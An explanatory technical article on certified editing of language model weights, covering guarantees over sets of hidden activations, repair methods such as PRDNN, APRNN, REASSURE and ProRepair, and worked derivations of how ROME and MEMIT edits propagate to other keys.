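# Guaranteeing language model edits over sets of hidden activations instead of text

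## What is an edit guarantee over hidden activations?

An edit guarantee over hidden activations is a mathematical proof that an edited language model behaves as intended whenever the activation vector entering the edited layer lies in a stated region. The idea combines model editing, which changes single facts or behaviours in a trained model without retraining it, with formal verification, which proves properties of programs and neural networks. Most of the difficulty lies in connecting the proof, which covers vectors inside the network, to the text that its users care about.

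### From a prompt to activations

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, stored as one row of a large table called the embedding matrix, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the prompt. The sum is the starting vector for that position. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the rest of the model as parallel columns, one per token, each with a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks that transform the vector. This design is called the transformer, and it is the standard architecture for large language models.

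The residual stream is the vector that travels up a column. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which both read from the stream and add their output back into it. Attention computes a weighted sum of information from the token positions it can access. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask hides every later token. The feed-forward layer works on each position separately, using the same weights, so only attention carries information between positions. After the last block, the model turns the last token's final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

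Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at layer *l* and token *i* as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}, \qquad m_i^{(l)} = W_{proj}\,\sigma\big(W_{fc}\,\gamma(a_i^{(l)} + h_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

where *h* is the residual stream, *a* the output of attention and *m* the output of the feed-forward layer. The feed-forward part has two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them, and γ rescales its input. A hidden activation is any vector in this computation, at a given layer and token position for a given prompt.

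### The feed-forward block as a memory

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this two-matrix formula is almost identical to a key-value memory's. The block compares its input with each row of the first matrix (a key) to get a coefficient, then adds up the corresponding rows of the second matrix (the values), weighted by those coefficients. The paper conjectured that each key responds to some pattern in the text so far and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this reading. The inner dimension there is typically four times that of the residual stream, so a block holds thousands of key-value pairs.

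Meng and colleagues draw the line elsewhere, and most work on editing follows them. They take the whole vector that comes out of σ as one key, and treat the second matrix *W* as a linear memory that maps many keys *k* to their values *v*, with *Wk* ≈ *v*. A key vector in this sense is the activation that enters the edited weight matrix. (Attention layers have "keys" too, which are unrelated.)

They looked there because of an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored single activations to their clean values. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared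 with up to 1.6 for attention outputs.

The subject key is the key vector at the last token of the subject's name. Earlier words in the prompt alter this vector, so a single subject has many possible subject keys. Meng and colleagues therefore averaged the key over 50 random prefixes of two to ten tokens.

### What an edit should change and what it should leave alone

A typical edit replaces one fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the editing method MEMIT, gives the example of making a model complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "baseball" instead of "basketball". Getting that one completion is weak evidence that the edit worked, since the change may depend on the exact wording and disappear when someone asks the question differently.

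*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formally states the usual requirements for an edit. The edited model must give the new answer to the exact query and be consistent with the new fact on paraphrases and on queries whose answers depend on that fact. Its output must also match the unedited model's on queries about unrelated knowledge, a requirement called preservation.

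A running example comes from *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2025). Suppose someone edits a model's answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The answer to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" should change too, but the answer to "The twin city of Portsmouth is" should not. Readers can easily tell which prompts the edit should affect, but this is harder to determine from the model's hidden activations. Rizwan and colleagues found that the activations for an unrelated prompt with similar wording, such as the Portsmouth one, are often closer to those for the edited prompt than the activations for a true paraphrase are.

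Editing methods do fail in this way. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited three models with MEMIT and then asked about a different property of the same subject. The models still gave the new answer in 70 to 75% of cases, as if a model edited to give Michael Jordan a new sport also named that sport as his birthplace. When the question kept the property but changed the subject, they gave the new answer in 18 to 21% of cases. The researchers' explanation is that the edit request specifies the model's behaviour on only one string. Infinitely many models meet that request but behave differently on everything else, and side effects of the editing method that nobody fully controls determine which of them results.

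### What a proof adds to testing

Researchers usually test an edited model on a few thousand prompts and report the share it gets right. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) sets a stricter goal, which is to turn a network into a new one that provably satisfies a given specification. The specification may list finitely many inputs, or it may describe a polytope, a flat-sided region that contains infinitely many. In one example, a network reads handwritten digits with 96.5% accuracy, but only 20% on images with fog. Each point on the straight line between a clear image and its foggy version is the same digit with a different amount of fog, and a repair over that line must make the network classify every point correctly. Retraining or fine-tuning on some foggy images might also achieve this, but neither guarantees it.

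*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that no finite set of deterministic tests that check only inputs and outputs can guarantee that an edit has removed a skill throughout a continuous region. Three extra neurons can produce a narrow spike that lies between neighbouring test values and is exactly zero at every tested point, so the skill survives in the spike while the network passes every test. An example constructed for the paper passed a grid of 40,401 points before a solver found an input where the skill survived, in a band 0.0006 wide. The flaw can also arise without an adversary, as ordinary training produced it in 3 of 160 small networks with four or five inputs. Random sampling can still bound how common such failures are, but it cannot rule them out.

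Prompts are discrete, so a tester could in principle try every prompt up to some length, though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> prompts of twenty tokens.

### Splitting the model in two places

To state a guarantee over activations, one cuts the model just before and just after the layer that changes. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, do this for a text classifier: a frozen part computes a vector from the text, one weight matrix acts on that vector, and fixed layers turn the result into a label. In general notation,

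$$f_W(p) = g\big(W\varphi(p)\big)$$

Here *p* is a prompt. The feature map φ is everything before the edited layer, and φ(*p*) is the activation that the prompt produces there. *W* is the edited layer, and *g* stands for the layers after it. An edit replaces *W* and leaves φ and *g* as they were. (Some editors leave *W* alone and override the layer's output instead, which fits the same picture.)

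Let *P* be the set of prompts that the edit should affect, and let *Q* be a condition on the output, for instance that the new city's token has a higher logit than every other token. What a user wants is a text guarantee:

> For every prompt *p* in *P*, the edited model's output on *p* satisfies *Q*.

What the methods in this field deliver is an activation guarantee, for some activation set *S*:

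> For every activation *h* in *S*, the output that the edited model computes from *h* satisfies *Q*.

The activation guarantee is much easier to prove than the text guarantee, mainly because it does not involve φ. But it implies the text guarantee only if φ(*p*) lies in *S* for every prompt *p* in *P*. When φ(*p*) lies in *S*, the activation guarantee applies to *h* = φ(*p*), and the output computed from that vector is the model's output on *p*. If φ(*p*) lies outside *S*, the model may well answer correctly, but the proof does not cover *p*.

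Coverage is the share of prompts in *P* that meet this condition, and the argument holds only if coverage is 100%. In the running example, the activation for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" must be in the same region as the activation for "The twin city of Pittsburgh is".

Preservation requires prompts outside *P* to have activations outside *S*. A false entry is a prompt that the edit should not affect but whose activation falls inside *S*. It does more damage than a gap in coverage because the proof applies to it in full. If the Portsmouth prompt has an activation in *S*, the edited model provably gives Pittsburgh's new twin city as the answer for Portsmouth. Avoiding false entries is enough to leave other prompts alone if the editor acts only inside *S*, but a change to *W* can alter the layer's output for activations far from *S* and needs a separate argument.

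Both conditions need to be checked. On a small transformer, Uddin and colleagues proved that an edit removes a skill throughout a ball of radius 0.0091 around the input embeddings. The smallest single-token change moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times that radius. So although the ball contains infinitely many vectors, it contains none produced by swapping a token in the input.

### Shapes of the activation set

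The choice of *S* settles both what a prover can handle and which prompts fall inside. The usual candidates are these.

- A point is one stored activation and nothing else.
- A ball is every activation within a fixed distance of a stored one. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) also works with two relatives of it: the ellipsoid, a ball stretched along some directions, and the box, which gives each coordinate its own lower and upper limit.
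- A polytope is a solid with flat faces, like a cut gem. One can describe it by its faces or, as Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, do, by its corners. The line of foggy images is a very thin one.
- A half-space is everything on one side of a flat wall.
- A cone is every activation whose direction lies within some angle of a chosen direction, whatever its length.
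- A subspace is a flat sheet through the origin that extends without end. It mostly serves preservation: an editor can choose a weight change that has no effect on any activation in the sheet.

The natural first choice for an edit to one prompt is a ball centred on that prompt's activation, which in the running example is the activation for "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". If the Portsmouth prompt lies nearer to the centre than the paraphrase does, as Rizwan and colleagues often observed, any ball large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the Portsmouth prompt. A better proof can't fix this, because the problem is where φ places the prompts.

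### Later layers read other positions too

The formula *g*(*W*φ(*p*)) treats the output as a function of one activation, but in most transformers that activation alone does not determine the output. The residual stream also carries information past the edited layer, and attention in later blocks uses information from every earlier token position as well as the one where φ(*p*) sits.

The prompts "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" and "Pittsburgh is a city in the state of" have exactly the same subject key if φ is taken at the last token of "Pittsburgh", because the mask hides later words from that position. The prompts call for different answers, and the model can give them only because later layers also use the words after the name. An activation guarantee stated for that key alone, with *Q* requiring the new twin city, would have to hold for both prompts, so a model that satisfied it would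 answer the second prompt with the twin city instead of Pennsylvania.

A complete statement of the guarantee must therefore include its assumptions about the other token positions. Fixing the activations there at their values in one prompt makes the proof narrower, while letting them vary over their own set makes it harder. Hsu and colleagues avoid this choice by editing the dense layer just before the final classification layer, since no later computation mixes token positions. A fact edit in the middle of a language model cannot avoid it, because the edit relies on later attention to carry the new fact from the subject's name to the end of the prompt.

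## Why is a guarantee easier to prove over activations than over text?

A vocabulary of *V* tokens gives *V*<sup>*n*</sup> prompts of length *n*, but their number alone would not prevent a proof. A picture of a handwritten digit also has an astronomical number of variants, but two pictures whose pixels differ slightly usually show the same digit, so a prover can treat a whole ball of pictures as one object. Prompts do not group in this way because token numbers are arbitrary labels, and tokens with neighbouring numbers may be unrelated.

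Counting changed words does not give a useful distance either. "The twin city of Portsmouth is" differs from the Pittsburgh prompt in one word, while the paraphrase "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" differs from it in all six positions. A region that allows enough changed words to include the paraphrase would also include the Portsmouth prompt. The region would also be large. If each word is one token and *V* is 50,000, about 300,000 prompts differ from the original in one token and about 37 billion differ in two.

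A proof about text also has to follow a set of prompts through every block before the edit, each of which applies attention and a nonlinear function. Verifying a network exactly is NP-hard, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the network's size. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at hundreds of neurons for exact verifiers and around 100,000 for approximate ones. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks with 6,400 neurons in each feed-forward layer, or about 307,000 for every token position.

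Defining the region at the edited layer removes all three obstacles from the proof. The region is then a set of vectors, so it has ordinary distances and a simple description. The remaining computation is *g*((*W* + Δ)*h*), where Δ is the change to the weights. The edit leaves the feature map φ unchanged, so the choice of Δ does not affect which prompts fall inside the region.

### Points, polytopes and balls

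The simplest case is one where everything after the edited layer is linear. Each token's logit is then the dot product of the layer's output with a fixed vector for that token. Let *a* be the new answer's vector minus a rival token's vector. The new answer beats the rival by at least *m* on the activation *h* when

$$a\cdot(W+\Delta)h \ge m$$

For a fixed *h*, this is a linear condition on Δ. Moving the known part to the right gives

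$$\sum_{i,j} a_i h_j\,\Delta_{ij} \;\ge\; m - a\cdot Wh$$

where every *a<sub>i</sub>h<sub>j</sub>* is a known number and only the entries of Δ are unknown. Each rival token contributes one such inequality. Finding the smallest Δ that satisfies them all is a linear program if one measures size by the largest entry or by the sum of absolute values. Solvers handle linear programs in polynomial time, and when no solution exists they prove that too. (If the residual stream adds a fixed vector *r* to the layer's output, *a*·*r* is just another constant to subtract from *m*.)

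A polytope contains infinitely many activations, but its corners decide the matter. Every point *h* of a polytope with corners *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v<sub>s</sub>* is a weighted average of them, with weights λ<sub>*i*</sub> that are non-negative and add up to 1. Since the left side is linear in *h* as well,

$$a\cdot(W+\Delta)h = \sum_i \lambda_i\; a\cdot(W+\Delta)v_i \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, m = m$$

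whenever the condition holds at each corner. So a requirement over the whole polytope becomes one linear inequality per corner and rival token.

A ball has no corners, but its worst point has a formula. Write *h* = *k* + *e*, where *k* is the stored key and *e* is any vector of length at most ρ. The margin is then

$$a\cdot(W+\Delta)k + \big((W+\Delta)^{\mathsf T}a\big)\cdot e$$

A dot product with a vector of length at most ρ is smallest when *e* has the full length and points in exactly the opposite direction, where it equals −ρ times the length of the other vector. The condition therefore holds over the entire ball exactly when

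$$a\cdot(W+\Delta)k \;-\; \rho\,\big\lVert (W+\Delta)^{\mathsf T}a\big\rVert \;\ge\; m$$

The first term is linear in Δ and the norm is convex in Δ, so the set of acceptable edits is convex, meaning any weighted average of two acceptable edits is also acceptable. Standard convex solvers can therefore find the best edit without getting stuck in local optima.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose that an edit makes (*W* + Δ)<sup>T</sup>*a* equal to (3, 4), that *k* = (2, 1), and that the new answer only has to win, so *m* = 0. The margin at the centre is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10, and the vector (3, 4) has length 5. Over the ball of radius 1, the worst margin is 10 − 5 = 5. At radius 2 it is zero, reached at the point (0.8, −0.6). Any larger ball contains activations where the rival wins, so the certified radius is 2.

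Multiplying the vector (3, 4) by ten would not enlarge that radius, because the margin and the norm would grow by the same factor. The radius grows only if the vector turns towards *k*, and it cannot exceed the length of *k*, which is √5, or about 2.24. A ball with a larger radius would contain the zero vector, where a purely linear layer outputs zero for every token, so no token scores higher than the others.

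The same example works for a box, in which each coordinate may vary by up to 1. Its corners are (3, 2), (3, 0), (1, 2) and (1, 0), with margins 17, 9, 11 and 3, so the worst margin is 3. Subtracting the sum of the coefficients' absolute values from the margin at the centre gives the same result, 10 − (3 + 4) = 3, without listing the corners. A box in *d* dimensions has 2<sup>*d*</sup> corners, but this shortcut adds only *d* absolute values.

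### Repairing networks that are not linear after the edit

Real networks have nonlinear layers after the edit, and most research on provable repair is about reducing the problem to a linear program despite them. This research began with image classifiers and aircraft controllers, whose inputs are lists of numbers with natural distances between them. The guarantees mostly covered sets of inputs, but the same methods apply to sets of hidden activations if the layers after the activation are treated as the whole network.

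In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides its input space into polytopes, called linear regions, and computes a different linear function on each. The difficulty, according to Sotoudeh and Thakur, is that changing a weight changes the linear function in a region and also moves the region's borders by switching neurons on or off. The weight's effect on the output at a fixed input therefore jumps as the weight changes, and repairing even one layer is NP-hard.

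Their solution, called PRDNN, splits the network into two copies. The activation copy keeps the old weights and decides which neurons are on. The value copy computes the output using those on-off decisions, and the editor changes one layer in this copy only. The borders cannot move, so the output is exactly linear in the weight change. In their small example, a network outputs −0.5 at input 0.5 and −1 at input 1.5, and the repair must bring those outputs into the ranges −1 to −0.8 and −0.2 to 0. The repaired outputs are

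$$-0.5 - 0.5\,\Delta_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1 - 1.5\,\Delta_2 + 1.5\,\Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

and the linear program finds the smallest solution, Δ<sub>2</sub> = 0.6 and Δ<sub>3</sub> ≈ 1.13. For single inputs this works with smooth neurons too, because the value copy can replace each one with its tangent line at the activation copy's value.

For a polytope, the method cuts it along the borders of the linear regions and imposes the requirement at every corner of every piece. One hundred lines between clear and foggy digits produced 16,024 corners. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, and the available tools could compute them only for lines and flat two-dimensional slices. A region defined at the edited layer would need fewer cuts, because only the layers from that layer on create borders inside it.

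Unlike an ordinary network, however, the result has two sets of weights, and its output can jump at the border between two regions because the edited linear functions may not meet there.

Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, keeps the original architecture. Checking corners is not enough in general, because the network can bend between them. In one of their examples, the output must lie between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. A repair that fixed only the two ends gave 0.35 and 0.4 there, but 0.532 at input 2. APRNN therefore picks a reference point in the polytope and requires every corner to have the same neurons on and off as that point. This makes the network linear over the whole polytope, so checking the corners is enough. These requirements are linear in the unknown weights, provided that the repair changes only the weights of one layer and, if needed, the biases of that layer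 and later ones.

The theorem requires the layers before the edited one to be linear over the region. If they are not, the method must adjust them too, one group after another. When the region is a set of activations at the edited layer, no earlier layers are involved, so the condition holds automatically.

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduces a different approach, REASSURE, which leaves the old weights unchanged and adds a small patch network for the linear region that contains the faulty input. One part of the patch computes a linear correction. Another outputs 1 throughout the region and drops to 0 just outside it, which switches the correction off elsewhere. In the paper's example, a network on the unit square should output at most 2, but in one region it computes 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1, which reaches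 3 at the corner (1, 1). The smallest correction is −½*x*<sub>1</sub> − ½*x*<sub>2</sub>, which lowers the output there to 2.

Fu and Li also avoid listing corners by describing the region by its faces, as the set of *x* with *Ax* ≤ *b*. By duality, a standard fact about linear programs, the largest value of *c*·*x* over that set equals the smallest value of *b*·*p* over non-negative vectors *p* with *A*<sup>T</sup>*p* = *c*. A requirement on every point of the region thus becomes a requirement that one suitable *p* exists, and the solver searches for *p* and the correction together. This helps because a region can have far fewer faces than corners. For example, a cube over all 784 pixels of a digit image has 1,568 faces but 2<sup>784</sup>, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, corners.

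Fu and Li prove that their repair tool, REASSURE, always meets the specification, but Tao and colleagues found exceptions. When two faulty inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements, the tool returns an incorrect network instead of reporting failure. They also found that the repairs did not carry over to similar inputs, even though each patched region contained infinitely many images. After REASSURE had fixed 100 foggy digits, accuracy on 9,000 other foggy digits did not rise, whereas APRNN raised it by 19 to 32 percentage points on the same three networks.

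The three methods reached the following sizes in their original experiments.

| Method | Repairs at single inputs | Repairs over regions |
|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) | SqueezeNet, 727,626 parameters, up to 752 images | Lines between images; two-dimensional slices of a five-dimensional aircraft controller |
| REASSURE, Fu and Li (2021) | A version of AlexNet, about 60 million parameters, up to 50 images | 87 linear regions of a three-dimensional aircraft controller |
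| APRNN, Tao and colleagues (2023) | VGG19, 143.7 million parameters, 50 images | Boxes of up to 16 dimensions, with 65,536 corners |

The 16-dimensional repair took 13,193 seconds. The number of corners limits this method, and the dimension of the surrounding space matters much less. Tao and colleagues repaired a digit classifier in 59 seconds over five polytopes in the full 784-dimensional pixel space, because each polytope had only seven corners, all rotated copies of one image. They also took 102 seconds to repair an aircraft controller over its entire valid input space, which they cut into 27,600 simplices (the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles). The controller reads only five numbers, so they could cover every valid input. A language model's text inputs don't form a comparable space that a proof could cover.

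### What stays hard

Some of the nonlinear steps in a language model are harmless. The softmax at the very end converts logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the condition that the new answer wins needs only the logits. Even a requirement on its probability follows from linear margins. If the new answer's logit exceeds each of 49,999 rivals by 15, its probability is at least

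$$\frac{1}{1+49{,}999\,e^{-15}} \approx 0.985$$

The final normalisation step divides the vector by a single positive number, which rescales all logits by the same factor. As long as the step adds no constant, it can't change which token has the highest logit. An edit to the last feed-forward layer is therefore close to the linear case, and Hsu and colleagues' editor takes advantage of a similarly late position in a text classifier.

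When the edit is made in an earlier block, the rescaling no longer cancels, because normalisation in a later block divides by a number that depends on the edited activation, and its result feeds further nonlinear layers. Attention makes the problem harder because it multiplies each position's value vector by a weight, and both can depend on the edit. The weight comes from a softmax over dot products, which may also multiply two edited quantities. The output is then far from linear in either Δ or *h*, so checking the corners no longer settles whether the guarantee holds.

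Another difficulty is that many language models use GELU neurons, whose smooth curve has no exactly straight pieces except in the limit. Tao and colleagues tried APRNN on a small digit classifier with GELU neurons and fixed 100 foggy digits in 8 seconds, but accuracy on clean digits fell by 42 percentage points. Forcing neurons into ranges where the curve is nearly straight evidently disturbs the network a great deal.

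Methods that don't require exact linearity usually bound each nonlinear function between two straight lines. If the input *z* to a ReLU neuron can lie anywhere from −1 to 1 over the region, its output is never above the line (*z* + 1)/2 and never below zero. At *z* = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows 0.5. A prover carries these bounds through each layer, and the gaps accumulate, so it may fail to prove something true. There is no gap if the neuron's input is always positive over the region. This is more likely when the region is small, so small regions are much easier to certify than large ones. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) lets such bounds depend on the new weights, which again leads to a linear program.

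High dimension makes any method that works with corners harder to use. A key vector in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 coordinates, so a box around it has 2<sup>6400</sup> corners, a number with more than 1,900 digits. Shapes with few corners fit a ball badly. The smallest regular simplex around a ball of radius ρ has only 6,401 corners, but each lies 6,400ρ from the centre. The higher-dimensional version of an octahedron has 12,800 corners, each 80ρ from the centre. A proof over either shape would cover the ball, but it would also have to hold at points far outside it, where the requirement may be false or the network may bend many times.

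Bounding methods don't have to check every corner of a region, because they need only the lower and upper limits of each coordinate. Ma and colleagues used them to repair all 36 aircraft-controller problems in their tests, where the best earlier method repaired 8, and to handle regions with 18 times as many dimensions. When the bounds were too loose, they split the region in half along one coordinate, chosen for its width and its estimated effect on the output, and tried again. Halving every coordinate at once would create a number of pieces that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

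### Choosing the layer

The region can also be placed at the embedding layer instead of in the middle of the model. The texts behind each vector are known exactly there, and checking whether a given prompt falls inside the region only requires looking up a few rows of the embedding matrix. But the proof then has to cover almost the whole model. Even on a small transformer, the ball that Uddin and colleagues certified at this layer was tiny.

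If the region is instead placed just before the last matrix, the derivation for balls is nearly exact and the proof takes a line of algebra. But φ is then almost the entire model. Computing φ(*p*) for one prompt takes one run of the model, but showing that every paraphrase of a prompt lands in the region would require pushing a set of texts through all those layers, with the same slack at every step. Moving the region later therefore makes the proof easier by leaving the nonlinear layers to the separate problem of showing that the region covers the paraphrases.

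Fu and Li observed a small version of this tradeoff in image networks. Their patch can start at a hidden layer, and it then corrects every image whose hidden features fall in the chosen region. On their version of AlexNet, they started at the third hidden layer from the end. The patch added about 500,000 parameters, 0.1% of what a patch starting from the pixels would have added, and they expected it to help with undetected faulty images that have similar features. But they could no longer guarantee that images far from the repaired one keep their old outputs, because two images that look nothing alike can have similar features. The guarantee still held for images whose features are far from those of the repaired one.

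Someone editing facts has less freedom to choose the layer, because experiments by Meng and colleagues suggest editing in the middle of the model. An edit at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL has about fifteen blocks before it and roughly thirty after it, so neither the proof nor the coverage question is easy.

Damage to other behaviour also depends on which layer is edited, but neither early nor late layers are consistently safer. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that late layers were safer in SqueezeNet. In their digit classifier, however, repairing the last layer over 100 lines took 18 seconds and lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 percentage points, while repairing the layer before it took 11 minutes and lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. Nawas, Tao and Thakur edit only the last layer of image transformers in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* and report that this works less well on other architectures.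 Ma and colleagues studied an image classifier that someone had tampered with so that a hidden trigger caused errors, and they attribute much of the damage from rep
air to late edits. APRNN's repair of the later layers lowered accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points, while their own method, which edits the early layers, lowered it by 1.5 points.

That method, ProRepair, reverses the arrangement considered so far by editing the layers before the region. For each faulty input, it starts with a small box around the input's hidden features and bounds the later layers' output over the box. If some requirement might fail, it shifts the box in the direction that most improves the bounds, and repeats this until every point in the box provably gives the right output. It then trains the early layers until the faulty input's features are inside the box. The later layers don't change, so the proof for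 the box stays valid. This construction covers every listed input. But training also changes φ for all other inputs, so any earlier measurement of which ones fall inside the box is out of date after the repair.

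## How far does a weight edit at one subject key reach?

Most methods for editing facts in language models compute the new weights from a formula, without solving a linear program or proving anything about a region of activations. The formula is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much of an edit reaches any other activation, and derive a guarantee over a ball of activations in a few lines.

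### How ROME writes a fact

The best-known of these editors is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built after locating where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. It changes the second feed-forward matrix *W* in one block (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL).

ROME computes the key *k*\* for a subject by averaging the subject's key over random prefixes. The prefixes improve ROME's score only slightly, from 86.1 to 89.2 on a 100-point scale that combines success on the edited prompt, on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects. Using longer prefixes or more of them made almost no difference.

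ROME next finds a target value *v*\*, the output the layer should produce for this key. It temporarily replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a substitute vector, then adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. A penalty keeps the predictions after "Michael Jordan is a" close to the original ones, so that changing his sport doesn't also change how the model categorizes him. The weights stay fixed during this search. The difference *r* = *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the full change the edit must add to the layer's output at *k*\*.

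Many weight changes Δ satisfy Δ*k*\* = *r*. ROME picks the one that disturbs ordinary text least, as measured by the average of ‖Δ*k*‖² over the keys *k* that such text produces. That average depends on the text only through the matrix *C*, the mean of *kk*<sup>T</sup>, which Meng and colleagues estimated from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia. (Researchers call *C* the key covariance, although they do not subtract the mean.) Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ*C* = Λ*k*\*<sup>T</sup> for some vector Λ, and the requirement Δ*k*\* = *r* then fixes Λ. The result is

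$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\mathsf T}}{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The factor *C*<sup>−1</sup> comes from whitening, a rescaling that shrinks the directions in which ordinary keys are large and stretches those in which they are small.

### The share that each key receives

Multiplying this Δ by an arbitrary key *k* gives

$$\Delta k = \alpha(k)\,r, \qquad \alpha(k) = \frac{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

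The edit adds the same vector *r* at every key, multiplied by a number α(*k*) called the propagation scalar. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) derived this scalar in *Knowledge in Superposition* to explain why repeated edits damage a model. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) named it in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* and used it to measure how much of an English edit reaches the same fact in other languages.

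At *k*\* itself the scalar is 1. For a nearby key *k* = *k*\* + *e*, with *e* no longer than ρ, it differs from 1 by the dot product of *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*\* with *e*, divided by the same denominator. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$|\alpha(k) - 1| \;\le\; \rho\,\frac{\lVert C^{-1}k_*\rVert}{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Some point on the surface of the ball reaches this limit, so no tighter bound exists for the ball as a whole.

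For a two-dimensional example, let *C* = diag(4, 0.25) and *k*\* = (2, 1). Then *C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*\* = (0.5, 4), which has length 4.03. The denominator is 2·0.5 + 1·4 = 5, so the scalar is α(*k*) = 0.1*k*<sub>1</sub> + 0.8*k*<sub>2</sub>, which changes by at most 0.81 per unit of distance. Every key within 0.25 of *k*\* therefore receives at least about 80% of the edit.

Keys far outside that ball can receive just as much of the edit. The last column of the table shows what the shares would be if the editor ignored the text statistics and used the identity matrix for *C*.

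| Key | Distance from *k*\* | Share with *C* = diag(4, 0.25) | Share with *C* = identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| (0, 10) | 9.2 | 800% | 200% |

The key (0, 1) receives 80% of the edit, even though it is eight times as far from *k*\* as the edge of the ball is. The key (2, 0) is closer to *k*\* but receives only 20%. Ordinary keys in this example are large in the first coordinate and small in the second, so ROME disturbs them least by making the edit depend mostly on the second coordinate.

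The keys that receive at least a share *t* are those with

$$(C^{-1}k_*)\cdot k \;\ge\; t\;k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*$$

which is a half-space. For *t* = 0.8 in the example, it is everything on or above the line *k*<sub>1</sub> + 8*k*<sub>2</sub> = 8. The ball guarantee is true because the ball fits on the right side of that line, apart from the rounding in "about 80%" (the exact radius for 80% is 0.248). But the half-space has no outer limit, and the share keeps growing with distance from the line. A proof that the edit works inside the ball is therefore compatible with the edit acting at full strength, or at eight times full strength, on keys that have nothing to do with the subject.

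### From the share to the layer's output

A share near 1 does not by itself put the layer's output near the target, because the unedited part *Wk* also varies from key to key. For *k* = *k*\* + *e*,

$$(W+\Delta)k - v_* \;=\; We + (\alpha(k)-1)\,r$$

Within distance ρ of *k*\*, the length of this drift is at most

$$\rho\left(\lVert W\rVert + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{\lVert C^{-1}k_*\rVert}{k_*^{\mathsf T}C^{-1}k_*}\right)$$

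where ‖*W*‖ is the largest factor by which *W* can stretch a vector. Suppose that *W* in the example is the identity and the target is (2, 6), so that *r* = (0, 5). Inside the ball of radius 0.25, the output then stays within 0.25 + 1.01 = 1.26 of the target. At the key (0, 1) the edited layer outputs (0, 5), which is 2.24 away, although that key also receives about 80% of the edit.

If a prover can show that the later layers give the new answer for every output within distance τ of *v*\*, dividing τ by the bracket above gives a certified radius around *k*\*. The proof would have to hold the rest of the computation fixed or bound it separately. Holding it fixed is a strong assumption, because a reworded prompt changes the key by changing the residual stream, which also carries that change past the edited layer.

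Another prompt may also require a different change. Verma and colleagues write the remaining error at a second key as *r*<sub>2</sub> − α*r*, where *r*<sub>2</sub> is the change that would produce the right answer at that key. If *r*<sub>2</sub> points in a different direction from *r*, no value of α brings the error to zero.

### Many facts at once

MEMIT, the editor from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extends the formula to thousands of facts. It places the subject keys side by side in a matrix *K* and the full changes in a matrix *R*, and computes

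$$\Delta = RK^{\mathsf T}(C_0 + KK^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$$

Here *C*<sub>0</sub> is the key covariance multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how much old associations count relative to new ones. MEMIT's update is a least-squares compromise between the two, so it does not hit its targets exactly. For a single fact, the edited key receives a share *s*/(1 + *s*) of the full change, where *s* = *k*\*<sup>T</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub><sup>−1</sup>*k*\*. This share would be 5/6 in the example if *C*<sub>0</sub> equaled *C*. Every other key receives a mixture of all the full changes, each with its own share.

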